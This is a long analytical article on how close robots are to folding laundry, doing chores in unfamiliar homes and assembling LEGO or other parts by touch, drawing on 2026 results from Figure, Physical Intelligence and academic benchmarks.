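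Pretraining on text and images from the web probably helped by making it possible to train a larger network and by helping it recognize what was in the camera images. It clearly improved how well the robots followed instructions, where π0 was well ahead of π0-small, but folding a shirt takes only one instruction. The image generator that helped on the UR5e also relied on web data, mostly pictures and video. The data on where to grip and how hard to pull came from people steering robot arms and from the robots' own attempts.

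### The laundromat and the shop worker

Weave, a startup that builds home robots, is the best example of robots folding laundry for pay. It described its results in a February post by Physical Intelligence (2026). Its robots fold T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers for a laundromat's customers, using Physical Intelligence's π0.6, the model from which π∗0.6 was developed. Remote staff take over when a fold goes wrong, so people still do part of the work. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training cut missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%, which is further evidence for the value of demonstrations. Weave's chart shows fewer than 20 interventions per full load before that change, which implies fewer than 10 after it.

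Weave was still a partner in October 2026, when Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers. The company's post, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), gives an inside-out garment as an example of the problems that partners run into. Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). For now, folding is a paid service in a few places, and there is limited evidence about what it costs to run.

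Robots have not met the survey's standard of folding as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. None of Physical Intelligence's tests compares the robot with a person folding by hand. Amin and colleagues write that practice brought their robot close to the speed of the expert who recorded the demonstrations, but that expert was controlling robot arms, which are slower than hands. A shop worker who takes 20 seconds to fold a T-shirt would fold 180 an hour, more than two and a half times the top of Physical Intelligence's scale. The worker can also handle buttons and inside-out sleeves without help.

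At least for T-shirts, robots are much closer to the standard in quality than in speed. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) treats shirt folding as a job that current VLAs can already do and focuses on doing it faster. It times the job done by a robot under remote control, a robot running the policy, and a person.

The survey, though, asked when folding would be feasible, which allows a laboratory a year to build the robot. Given how much practice has sped up folding, a laboratory trying to match a shop worker on T-shirts alone might succeed within a year. Matching one on everything in the basket looks further off. The 2016 respondents' forecast of 2022 was wrong by either standard. The 2022 respondents, who moved the date to 2027, may prove only slightly early.

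## Doing chores in an unfamiliar home

Most of the folding robots worked at a table that their makers had set up. A household robot would have to handle the buyer's own towels, rugs and lighting, and a policy trained in one kitchen may fail in another. Developers often got around this by recording training data where the robot would later perform. Helix 02, a model for humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure, could unload a dishwasher and ran a logistics operation for 200 hours on its own, but it depended on data from the same surroundings, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

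In September 2026 Figure tested the next version, Helix 2.5, in homes that the robot had never entered. Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores, compared with about 8% for the same model without pretraining on human behaviour.

### Thirty rented homes

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced the test on 17 September, writing that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The homes and objects were new to the robots but the chores were not, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post that summarizes Figure's write-up in detail.

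Figure trained a base model on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It then trained three copies of that model, each on recordings of one chore made outside the 30 test homes. The resulting policies stayed the same in every home. Figure had set aside the test toys, towels and bedding, and it used an AI model, with human review, to check that none of them appeared in the chore recordings. It chose which version of each policy to test without using results from the 30 homes. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

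Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without straightening them, or messed up the bed. The robot made 140 attempts at each chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
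| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

There was no partial credit. A towel that the robot folded but left on the table counted as a failure, as did any trial that ended because a person had to step in for safety. Figure's text gives 9% for the version without Index, but its chart gives 8%, which matches the 8.3% calculated from the counts.

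The comparison is fair. Both versions had the same network design, training settings and chore recordings, and the only planned difference was that one started from the Index-trained model and the other from random numbers. Figure ran the trials blind, so that the evaluators would not know which version they were watching. With 140 trials per chore, luck can't explain gaps this large.

Scoring whole chores makes the gap look wider than scoring single actions would. If a living room has 14 toys and the robot puts away each one with independent probability p, it finishes the room with probability p¹⁴. A 40% success rate then implies a p of about 94%, and the 5% rate without pretraining implies about 81%. Pretraining would therefore have cut failures per toy from roughly one in five to one in sixteen. To finish the room nine times out of ten, the robot would need a p of about 99.3%. These figures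 are rough because a dark room or a thick rug affects every toy in it, so the attempts are not fully independent.

For one chore, Figure also compared Helix 2.5, which is better pretrained, with a Helix 02 policy that had learned in the place where Figure tested it. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much chore data. This is the most direct evidence on whether a skill carries over to a new place. Since Helix 2.5 often failed in new homes, the older policy must also have often failed in a familiar place. Some of the failures in the 30 homes therefore probably came from a general lack of skill at the chores rather than the unfamiliar setting. Figure would have to test Helix 2.5 in a home it had trained in to show how many.

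### Objections to the 56%

Competitors responded quickly, and *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes two of their criticisms. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday, which makes the rival home robot Memo, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday reports that its own robot folded 778 of 785 garments. At that rate it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's four towels, though the robots, cloth and settings all differ.

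Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur who is also developing humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its numbers but argued that they prove the opposite of what Figure says. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so a 44% failure rate means that learning by imitation does not generalise. This definition treats reliability as part of generalisation. A policy that failed half the time both in its own laboratory and everywhere else would have transferred its skill perfectly, yet it would be useless to a customer. Figure's results look more like that case than like a skill that stops working in an unfamiliar home.

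Ensslen's objection is stronger when applied to how the robot fails. Some roboticists now expect a robot to work out why an attempt failed and try something else, partly because GPT-6 does this when it controls a robot arm. Helix 2.5 shows some of this behaviour. It steps back when it is standing in the wrong spot and walks around the bed to fix a bad fold in the duvet. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one of Figure's videos, the robot missed the last toy and then reached for it from another angle. Figure thinks this self-correction is among the most important effects of the pretraining, but it gives examples rather than a measurement.

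The three chores also leave out much of what makes homes difficult, such as stairs, heat, water and crockery. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds children, pets and unpredictable people to the list of things a product would have to handle. Rented homes are probably emptier and tidier than lived-in ones, and 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. Figure also picked the chores and did the scoring itself. The company does caution that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

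Speed is a smaller problem in this test than in others. In one video, the robot cleared a room of toys in about a minute and a half, putting them into a basket that a person handed to it. But four towels took it more than five minutes, which is slow for a job that most people do without much thought.

### The sweet potato and the air fryer

Helix 2.5 did known chores in new places. Physical Intelligence set a harder test in April 2026, when it tried π0.7, the general model that also folds T-shirts, on a chore for which the company had recorded no demonstrations.

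Ai and colleagues first tested robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, for tasks that included tidying, opening furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions correctly than the company's two previous models. These were still familiar kinds of job. In a harder test, the team asked a two-armed mobile robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer.

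When the robot got only that one sentence, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. The team then coached it with a separate command for each step, such as grasping the handle with the left hand, and it did much better. After several such sessions, the team used the commands to train a second model to produce the steps, so that the robot could work through the job without a coach. No one steered the arms to demonstrate the task.

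According to an interview reported in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task to the model. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, said that sometimes "the failure mode is not on the robot or on the model" but on the people writing the prompts.

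Shi gave no count of attempts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a jump that large is still informative. Half an hour of rewording can't teach a robot to grip a handle, so the robot must already have been capable of the movements, and the short instruction failed to trigger them. Language models can help with this directly because they are good at breaking a job into steps. The effect of wording also makes a single success rate hard to interpret. A tester who words instructions badly will underrate the robot, while the average buyer, who has not had half an hour of practice with each appliance, may get worse results than a practiced tester.

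To see how new the task was, Ai and colleagues searched their training data for anything similar. They found two recordings, from a home, of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. They describe these as looking "quite different" from what their robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the DROID clip shows a robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is most of the task with a bottle in place of the sweet potato.

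Researchers have long argued about the same question in language models, where test questions sometimes turn out to have been in the training text. Physical Intelligence concedes that it has so much varied data that it can hardly be certain which tasks are new. It also argues that the distinction makes little practical difference, because recombining known pieces is what it means by generalisation. That is right for a customer, but the distinction matters a good deal to a forecaster, because a robot that needs one similar clip for every appliance will improve only as fast as someone collects the clips. Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings would give strong evidence of whether it needs such clips.

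Even on the sceptical reading, the robot did something that Helix 2.5 didn't attempt. The DROID clip shows a different robot with one arm, so π0.7 at least had to apply what it had learned to another robot. The team thinks the model's knowledge of air fryers comes from a mixture of robot recordings and the web images and text used to train its language model.

### A hundred thousand years of reading

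If the robot has to have seen something similar, the amount and variety of data decide how many homes and chores it can handle. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robotics faces a 100,000-year data gap. The figure is an estimate of how long one person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A calculation with round numbers gives about the same result. Take 15 trillion tokens, assume three-quarters of a word per token, and let the reader manage 240 words a minute:

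15,000,000,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 780 million hours ≈ 89,000 years,

with no breaks for sleep. The 10,000 hours of robot recordings behind π0, Physical Intelligence's first model, come to a little over one year.

The comparison matches hours of reading with hours of robot recordings, which contain very different amounts of data. An hour of reading covers about 14,400 words. An hour of recordings from a two-armed robot contains 50 movements a second with 14 numbers each, or about 2.5 million numbers, plus camera images. The gap is much smaller when counted this way, but each movement is nearly the same as the one before it, and an hour of folding in one room adds very little to the first few minutes. Nobody knows how many hours a robot needs, so the 100,000 years is better read as an illustration of scale than as a target. Goldberg concludes that robots will need conventional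 engineering as well as data.

Figure and Physical Intelligence are betting on more data. There are three main ways to get it.

### More hours at the controls

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data because it records exactly what the robot sensed and what its motors did. It is also slow, since each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's work. Ten thousand operators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record 20 million hours annually and need 39 years to reach 780 million.

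Variety can make up for some of the missing hours. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model that came before π0.6, did chores in homes that were not in its training data, and its makers had only about 400 hours of recordings from the mobile robots they used in the tests. The rest of the training data came from elsewhere. To find out which parts mattered, Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model with one source missing:

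| Training data | Success rate, cases like the training data | Instructions followed, cases unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 80% |
| Without older recordings from other types of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Without recordings from many other places | 57% | 33% |

The recordings from many places came from stationary robots that the company had set up in many other homes. Leaving these recordings out of training hurt performance far more than leaving out the web data. Web data made almost no difference to success in familiar cases and a moderate difference to following instructions in unfamiliar ones, much as it had for RT-2, Google's 2023 model. So a robot that has to work in new homes seems to benefit most from training on recordings from many homes, and somewhat less from web data.

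### Video of people

People do chores in millions of homes every day, and they can film them without a robot. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to record themselves cooking, cleaning and working. After four months, people in 108 countries had downloaded it 264,000 times, and about 44,000 people were contributing each week. Users had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. Every thousand hours of footage includes 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Figure had previously tried buying data, but found that sellers couldn't supply enough volume or variety.

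The app receives about 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,000 hours a day. At that pace Figure would need about 50 years to collect 780 million hours. The company says it is on a path to 100 times as much, which would shorten that to about six months. These figures count raw uploads, before Figure's software and staff discard poor footage, look for contributors who are cheating, remove near-duplicates, and rebalance the rest so that common chores don't crowd out rare ones.

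Human video shows where a hand went, but unlike teleoperation it doesn't record how hard the hand pressed. Human hands also differ from robot grippers. Figure's *Project Go-Big* argues that such differences matter less for humanoids because they see from about the same height as a person and have similar joints. Figure had earlier used human video alone to teach a robot to find its way around a home, a task in which the shape of the hand hardly matters.

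The Helix 2.5 test is the best evidence so far that video also helps robots handle objects. Its base model learned from Index alone, while Helix 02 started from a vision-language model. So the strongest result in unfamiliar homes used the language-model method of pretraining on a huge mixed collection and then adapting, but it didn't use any knowledge from language models. No test chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, which makes it less likely that the result came from heavy training on one chore.

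Physical Intelligence found that human video helps a robot model most when the model has already trained on robot data covering many tasks, places and robot types. Its researchers pretrained models on robot data of increasing variety, then added the same human video to each in the last stage of training. With the broadly pretrained models, the video let robots tidy a home and clear away objects that appeared nowhere in the robot data. Physical Intelligence found a likely reason in the models' internal representations. A model with little pretraining represents a human hand lifting a cup and a gripper lifting a cup as unrelated, so what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. In models with broad pretraining, the two representations were similar.

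Figure used the opposite order, training on data from people first and robots second, and that also worked. The two results are compatible because Figure used far more video. They suggest that someone still has to record a lot of robot data, which Figure needed for each of its three chores.

Figure also tested whether more video keeps helping. It pretrained four models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index, gave them all the same training afterwards, and measured each one's error in predicting the robot's movements in recordings it hadn't seen. The error fell in a regular way with each doubling. Figure used the results from the first three models to forecast the fourth's error before training it. The forecast missed by 0.54% of the total drop in error from the first model to the fourth.

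The forecast was impressively accurate, but it covered prediction error rather than finished chores. A lower prediction error ought to mean better movements, but chores are long and small mistakes add up, so success could rise quickly, slowly or in jumps as the error falls. Figure's controlled comparison of finished chores has only two points, with and without Index, which is too few to establish a curve. Figure is spending as if the trend will hold. It has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over twelve months, and 极客公园 reports an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing power from the provider Nscale, starting in the second half of 2027.

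### Simulators that learn from video

Robots practise running in simulators that engineers build from the equations of physics, but few people would try to simulate a whole kitchen this way. A newer approach is to train a neural network, often called a world model, on video until it can generate plausible images of what will happen next. It can learn from web video of many kinds of rooms, including places where no robot has ever been.

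The image generator that helped π0.7 fold shirts on industrial arms started as an open model with 14 billion parameters. Ai and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings, video of people and web data.

This helped in one of their tests, where the training data included many robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but none doing the reverse. A policy that has seen a scene end the same way every time tends to repeat what it saw and ignore its instructions. When the team asked for the food to go from the microwave to the fridge, the policy succeeded only with the generated pictures. The world model gave the policy a better idea of the goal, but the policy still had to supply the movements, which it had learned from robot recordings.

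### Robots that customers can order

Data from real customers would be the most varied, which is one reason companies want robots in homes before the robots work well. 1X's humanoid NEO, for example, will rely on remote staff for unfamiliar chores. As of autumn 2026, the company's order page still listed 2026 as the start of US deliveries, according to Market Business News. Subscribers will get their robots after the early buyers, and deliveries to other countries will start in 2027 or later.

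If NEO does one chore in ten alone and a person remotely steers it through the other nine, the owner has in effect hired a cleaner who works through a robot and can see into the house. Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and who uses the recordings. The most useful measure of progress would be the monthly share of the robot's working time during which a person controls it. A falling share would show that the robot is learning from the recordings. Sales figures can't show this, because a company with enough operators can sell robots that aren't learning.

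Figure's 56% gives some idea of how much help a household would need today. If a family asked for three such chores a day, the robot would finish about 12 of the 21 each week and leave nine for someone else. The family would also have to check all 21, since a robot may not detect that it has left a job unfinished.

Figure does not yet sell its robot to households. Business customers pay $89,000 for each Figure 03 and must order at least ten, NOWnews reports. Adcock has talked of renting robots to homes for about $600 a month and later selling them for less than $20,000, but Figure has set no date. For now, customers can use Figure's app to book one of the people who record for Index to come and help with chores. The company says a robot will eventually do the work.

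The dates that Andrew Ng and the 2016 report by Stone, Brooks and colleagues gave for home robots have passed without a product that does the chores unaided. Rodney Brooks's own 2018 predictions have held up better. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home no earlier than 2026. Figure's test took place that year and covered clutter and narrow spaces, but not steps. If NEO reaches its first buyers on schedule, a $20,000 home robot will be on the market about four years before his earliest date for an expensive one. Brooks could fairly reply that his prediction was about a robot that gets around the house by itself, so one that relies on a remote operator doesn't count.

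## Assembly and other handwork that depends on touch

Robots are still much worse at jobs where parts have to fit together, or where the hand has to judge how hard to press, than at handling the toys, towels and duvets in Figure's test homes. A toy dropped three centimetres to the left still lands in the basket, but a plastic brick a millimetre off doesn't lock, and a screw that goes in at an angle ruins the thread. The 2016 survey group expected robots to be able to build any LEGO set by 2024, but nobody has shown one that can.

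### Any LEGO set

The survey's wording rules out specialised hardware and choosing only easy sets. Most research robots work with Duplo, Lego's bricks for toddlers, which have studs 16 mm apart instead of the standard 8 mm.

In *WorkBenchMark*, Ma, Swoboda and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on 400 Duplo builds they created for a simulated robot arm, at four levels of difficulty. One version followed step-by-step instructions written by Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other had extra training on simulated Duplo demonstrations.

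The team also built a more conventional system that finds the building order by taking the finished model apart in software. If the model is a bridge, the beam has to come off before the pillars, so the robot must place the pillars first. The planner removes a brick only if the gripper could reach it and the remaining structure would stay upright when the robot later pressed that brick back on. Ready-made vision models then locate each brick on the table, and motion-planning software moves the arm.

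| Simulated builds, 100 per level | π0.5 with Gemini's instructions | π0.5 with Duplo training | Planner and motion software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack 2 bricks | 70% | 82% | 94% |
| Stack 3 to 5 bricks | 59% | 63% | 87% |
| Shapes of 3 to 12 bricks | 19% | 23% | 67% |
| Shapes of 3 to 12 bricks with overhangs | 5% | 2% | 62% |

When the team gave π0.5 the planner's correct building order in place of Gemini's instructions, the results did not clearly improve, because the model couldn't put the bricks in the planned positions. On the hardest level, about 88% of the bricks that either version left in the building area were not attached to the main structure. On a real arm, the conventional system completed nine, nine and seven out of ten builds at the three easier levels.

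A learned policy can do better when it has less to learn. *BrickCraft* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes every step as attaching one brick to another at a given angle and a given offset, counted in studs. Seven such skills, learned from 865 demonstrations, cover a large number of designs. Before each step, software dims the robot's camera image to a quarter of its brightness everywhere except on the two bricks involved. The robot placed its brick correctly in 86.25% of 240 attempts, and did about as well on new structures as on familiar ones. A version of π0.5 that instead received a picture of the desired result stayed below 50%.

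Yu and colleagues then tried seven longer builds. In each, the robot placed more than 80% of the bricks on average, but it finished larger models less often. People had placed the first brick and sorted the others onto supply rails.

Robot-built brick models usually have fewer than 50 bricks, according to *BrickSim* (2026). *Prompt-to-Product* (2025) describes a two-armed system that built every test design on its first attempt, including a vessel on which an earlier system had averaged 33.7 bricks per try and succeeded one try in three. Many robots that handle ordinary LEGO bricks use purpose-made tools. According to *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), earlier systems relied on such tools and on the precision of industrial arms, but small positioning errors still built up in delicate models. Specialised tools also break the survey's rule about hardware.

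A much larger build took place in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *上海2026世界人工智能大會 6台機械人合作精確拼裝3.5米積木長城* (am730, 2026) reports that six robots from the Chinese startup Yuanli Lingji assembled a model of the Great Wall 3.5 metres long from more than 80,000 miniature bricks. They worked for 15 hours without remote control and corrected their own mistakes. Each robot placed a brick about every four seconds on average, compared with 15.5 seconds for each step in Yu and colleagues' longer builds. That pace suggests that the robots didn't have to search a mixed pile for each piece.

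The wall shows that robots can now press small bricks together accurately for hours, but the company chose its single, highly repetitive design. A set from a toy shop may contain hinges, axles, gears and dozens of brick shapes, and the builder must work out from drawings where each one goes. Within a year, a well-funded laboratory could probably build a robot that assembles one chosen set. A robot that can assemble any set, as the survey specified, looks considerably further off, so the 2022 group's forecast of 2027 is likely to prove too early as well.

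### Furniture, connectors and house wiring

*Manual2Skill* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to turn the drawings in IKEA manuals into a sequence of steps, estimates the position of each part, and assembles the furniture with two robot arms. The team tested it on a stool, a shelf, a chair and a box, with ten trials, and it beat an earlier method. They left for later work a policy that would adjust the arms' movements during assembly, which a robot needs when a peg meets the edge of its hole.

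Nvidia has shown robots installing graphics cards in computer motherboards, one of the tighter fits in consumer electronics. In the demonstration, described by the Russian news site Rambler in *Роботы Nvidia научились сами устанавливать видеокарты в материнские платы*, one arm picks up a card and passes it to another, which pushes it into its slot. Nobody taught the robots the movements. The researchers gave eight AI agents a group of robots, some computing power and an instruction to solve the task as quickly as possible without mistakes. The agents tried things out, read articles online, discussed the results and tried again. They also learned to sort small metal pins and trim cable ties. They found a solution sooner when more robots worked at once. AI agents may contribute more to handwork by running experiments that engineers would otherwise run than by writing plans.

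Wiring a new house, which the 2023 survey group expected to become feasible around 2040, includes movements like these. An electrician pushes in connectors and trims ties, but also feeds limp cable through holes in the framing, strips insulation without nicking the copper, and tightens terminals firmly without overtightening them. The job lasts days, and the inside of a wall differs from room to room, whereas a motherboard slot always has the same shape and can be held in a fixture. The 17-year forecast was more cautious than those for LEGO and laundry, and the assembly results of 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that wiring will become feasible before 2040.

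### Holson's medals

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 household tasks meant to be just beyond what robots could do. Holson thought that folding laundry happened to suit the existing methods, in which people recorded demonstrations by steering robots with little information about force, little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and no sense of touch. Judging from videos, Holson estimated the robots' precision at about 1 to 3 cm, which is good enough for folding a towel but not for assembling LEGO, where a 1 cm error misses by more than a whole stud.

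To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task autonomously, in one uncut video at normal speed, within ten times the time Holson had taken. Holson expected that robots would need a month or two to achieve the easiest tasks and a year or more for the hardest. By January 2026, robots had done 12 of the 15 tasks.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
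| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
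| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence's ten results came about three and a half months after the list appeared. A medal marks one filmed success, but *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%. On average, the robots got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks, including the sock task, needed less than nine hours of new demonstrations. Almost all took the robot four to ten times as long as a person, according to Understanding AI.

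To test how much its earlier robot training mattered, the company also gave the same demonstrations to a vision-language model that had never trained on robots. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way on average. General knowledge from text and pictures helps a lot with understanding a request, but it was almost no help here without a large stock of recorded robot movement.

Physical Intelligence says its hardware kept it from winning two of the remaining gold medals. Its gripper is too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve and can't peel an orange. The robot did peel one with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* credits the company with 11 tasks, perhaps because it counts the orange. Part of the key task also remains undone. In Holson's original version, a bunch of keys was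 dropped into the robot's palm, and the robot had to line up the right one without putting them down. Physical Intelligence's robot instead picked its key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it round.

In January 2026, Holson responded with 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk using the shell, hammering a nail flush with the wood, opening a granola bar, putting on a fitted sheet, sorting five playing cards in the hand and getting into a car. Several require quick movement or a strong grip on a tool, which the first list mostly avoided. As of early September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

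The nearest candidate is making a bed. Earlier in 2026 Figure showed two of its humanoids tidying a bedroom together in under two minutes. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes them lifting, spreading and smoothing a comforter, and techAU's *The end of house chores* adds that they arranged the pillows. Holson's rules also require a top sheet and a bottom sheet, so the video doesn't qualify. Figure's September test in 30 homes doesn't either, since it scored only pillows and a duvet. Sheets have to go on first and lie flat under the comforter, which can itself lie loosely. Figure might well win this medal soon if it tried.

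Chinese organisers included similar jobs, bed-making and moving luggage, in the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Make Beds, Move Luggage in China's Latest Work Test* (2026). Robots struggled to hammer nails at the games where a humanoid outran Usain Bolt, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

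### What happens when surfaces meet

Contact is difficult partly because force goes from nothing to a great deal over a tiny distance. To a first approximation, a hard object pushes back like a very stiff spring:

F = k·x,

where x is how far the robot has tried to move past the point of contact and k is the stiffness. Suppose k is 100 newtons per millimetre, a plausible figure for hard plastic held in a rigid gripper. A hand that stops a tenth of a millimetre short of the brick exerts no force. A tenth of a millimetre too far gives 10 newtons, the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour, and half a millimetre gives 50. Yu and colleagues' policy sends ten commands a second. If the hand were descending at 2 cm a second, it would travel 2 mm between one command and the next, enough for 200 newtons if nothing gave way. Real robots avoid this with soft fingertips and controllers that yield when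 something pushes back, but then the hand no longer goes exactly where the policy sends it.

A gripped object can also start to slip abruptly. It stays in the grip as long as the sideways load on each finger is less than μ·N, where N is how hard the finger presses and μ is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the surfaces. An egg weighs about 0.6 newtons, so with two fingers and μ = 0.3, each finger has to press with at least 1 newton. If the shell is wet and μ drops to 0.15, the minimum doubles. The egg looks the same in both cases until it starts to slide, and the robot then has a fraction of a second to squeeze harder without cracking it.

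Cameras miss most of this. A brick that is fully pressed down and one that is a few tenths of a millimetre short look nearly identical, and the gripper often hides the joint. When Yu and colleagues removed the force readings from their policy, its success rate over 40 attempts fell from 90% to 67.5%. Without them, the policy sometimes let go before pressing hard enough to lock the bricks.

Contact also spoils the simulators that made robot running possible. If a simulated brick of 10 grams touches a surface of the stiffness above, a common way of calculating its motion becomes unstable unless each time step is shorter than

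2·√(m/k) = 2·√(0.01 kg ÷ 100,000 N/m) ≈ 0.0006 seconds.

Simulating a brick model requires updating the contacts at every stud together, more than 1,500 times per simulated second. *BrickSim*, a simulator built for this purpose, runs in real time only for models of fewer than 50 bricks.

Making a simulation accurate is harder than making it fast. In running, a small error in the simulated friction shifts a stride slightly, and the next stride can correct for it. In assembly, a difference of 0.2 mm in a simulated peg's position may determine whether it slides into the hole or catches on the rim and tilts. A policy trained on the wrong outcome learns to respond to events that won't happen on the real robot.

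### Brooks's case for touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies training robots mainly on video were collecting the wrong data. He mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to teach robots manual skills from recordings of people.

Brooks points out that engineers prepared the data for machine learning's great successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling, although developers usually describe these systems as having learned everything from raw data. Speech systems break sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image systems preserve the arrangement of neighbouring pixels and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, a design inspired by research on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models receive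 text already divided into tokens. These methods depend on long experience of recording sound, pictures and writing so that people elsewhere could understand them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it somewhere and play it back.

Brooks then argues that human hands depend on touch. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This normally takes her seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed with an anaesthetic, she takes four times as long, fumbling repeatedly and failing to pick up a match that has fallen on the table. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object beginning to slip, which a camera would detect too late.

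Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. He had already written in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He tracks this forecast with his others in a yearly scorecard, but it will be hard to score because "pathetic" has no threshold and "deployable" excludes anything that works only in a laboratory.

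The history of preprocessing suggests that touch data is necessary but can't prove it, since a new method might work from pictures alone. The match experiment is better evidence, but it supports a weaker claim than Brooks draws from it. Losing fingertip touch made the woman slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. The robots that won Holson's medals were also slow and clumsy. The woman did have advantages over a robot with only cameras, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

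### Seeing force through a camera

Brooks had cited Holson's 15 tasks as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lacked. Three months later, Physical Intelligence did ten of them with robots that had no force sensors. Holson, who had worked with Brooks at Robust.AI, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, but training on enough demonstrations worked without it.

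Physical Intelligence and Sunday both mount a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers. The camera shows how things bend under force, though it can't measure the force itself. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife flexes and the bread squashes, and a policy can learn how much squashing is right. The amount a material gives way is roughly the force divided by its stiffness. A rubber fingertip with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre gives way by 2 mm under 2 newtons, which a nearby camera can easily detect. Hard plastic at 100 newtons per millimetre moves by 0.02 mm under the same force, which is too little for the camera to detect. Cameras should therefore be adequate for bread, cloth and sponges, or for gentle work with soft fingers, but poor at telling whether a rigid part is fully inserted.

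The tests with bricks fit this. Yu and colleagues' robot had two cameras, one of them on its wrist, and still gained 22.5 percentage points from force readings. These were crude, as the robot had no artificial skin and software estimated the force on its hand from the effort in its joints. Vision matters as well. The earlier LEGO systems described in *Eye-in-Finger* had force feedback but no cameras to correct their errors, which accumulated. The system in *Prompt-to-Product* outperformed its predecessor after its makers added perception. For parts that lock together, the evidence favours using both force sensing and vision.

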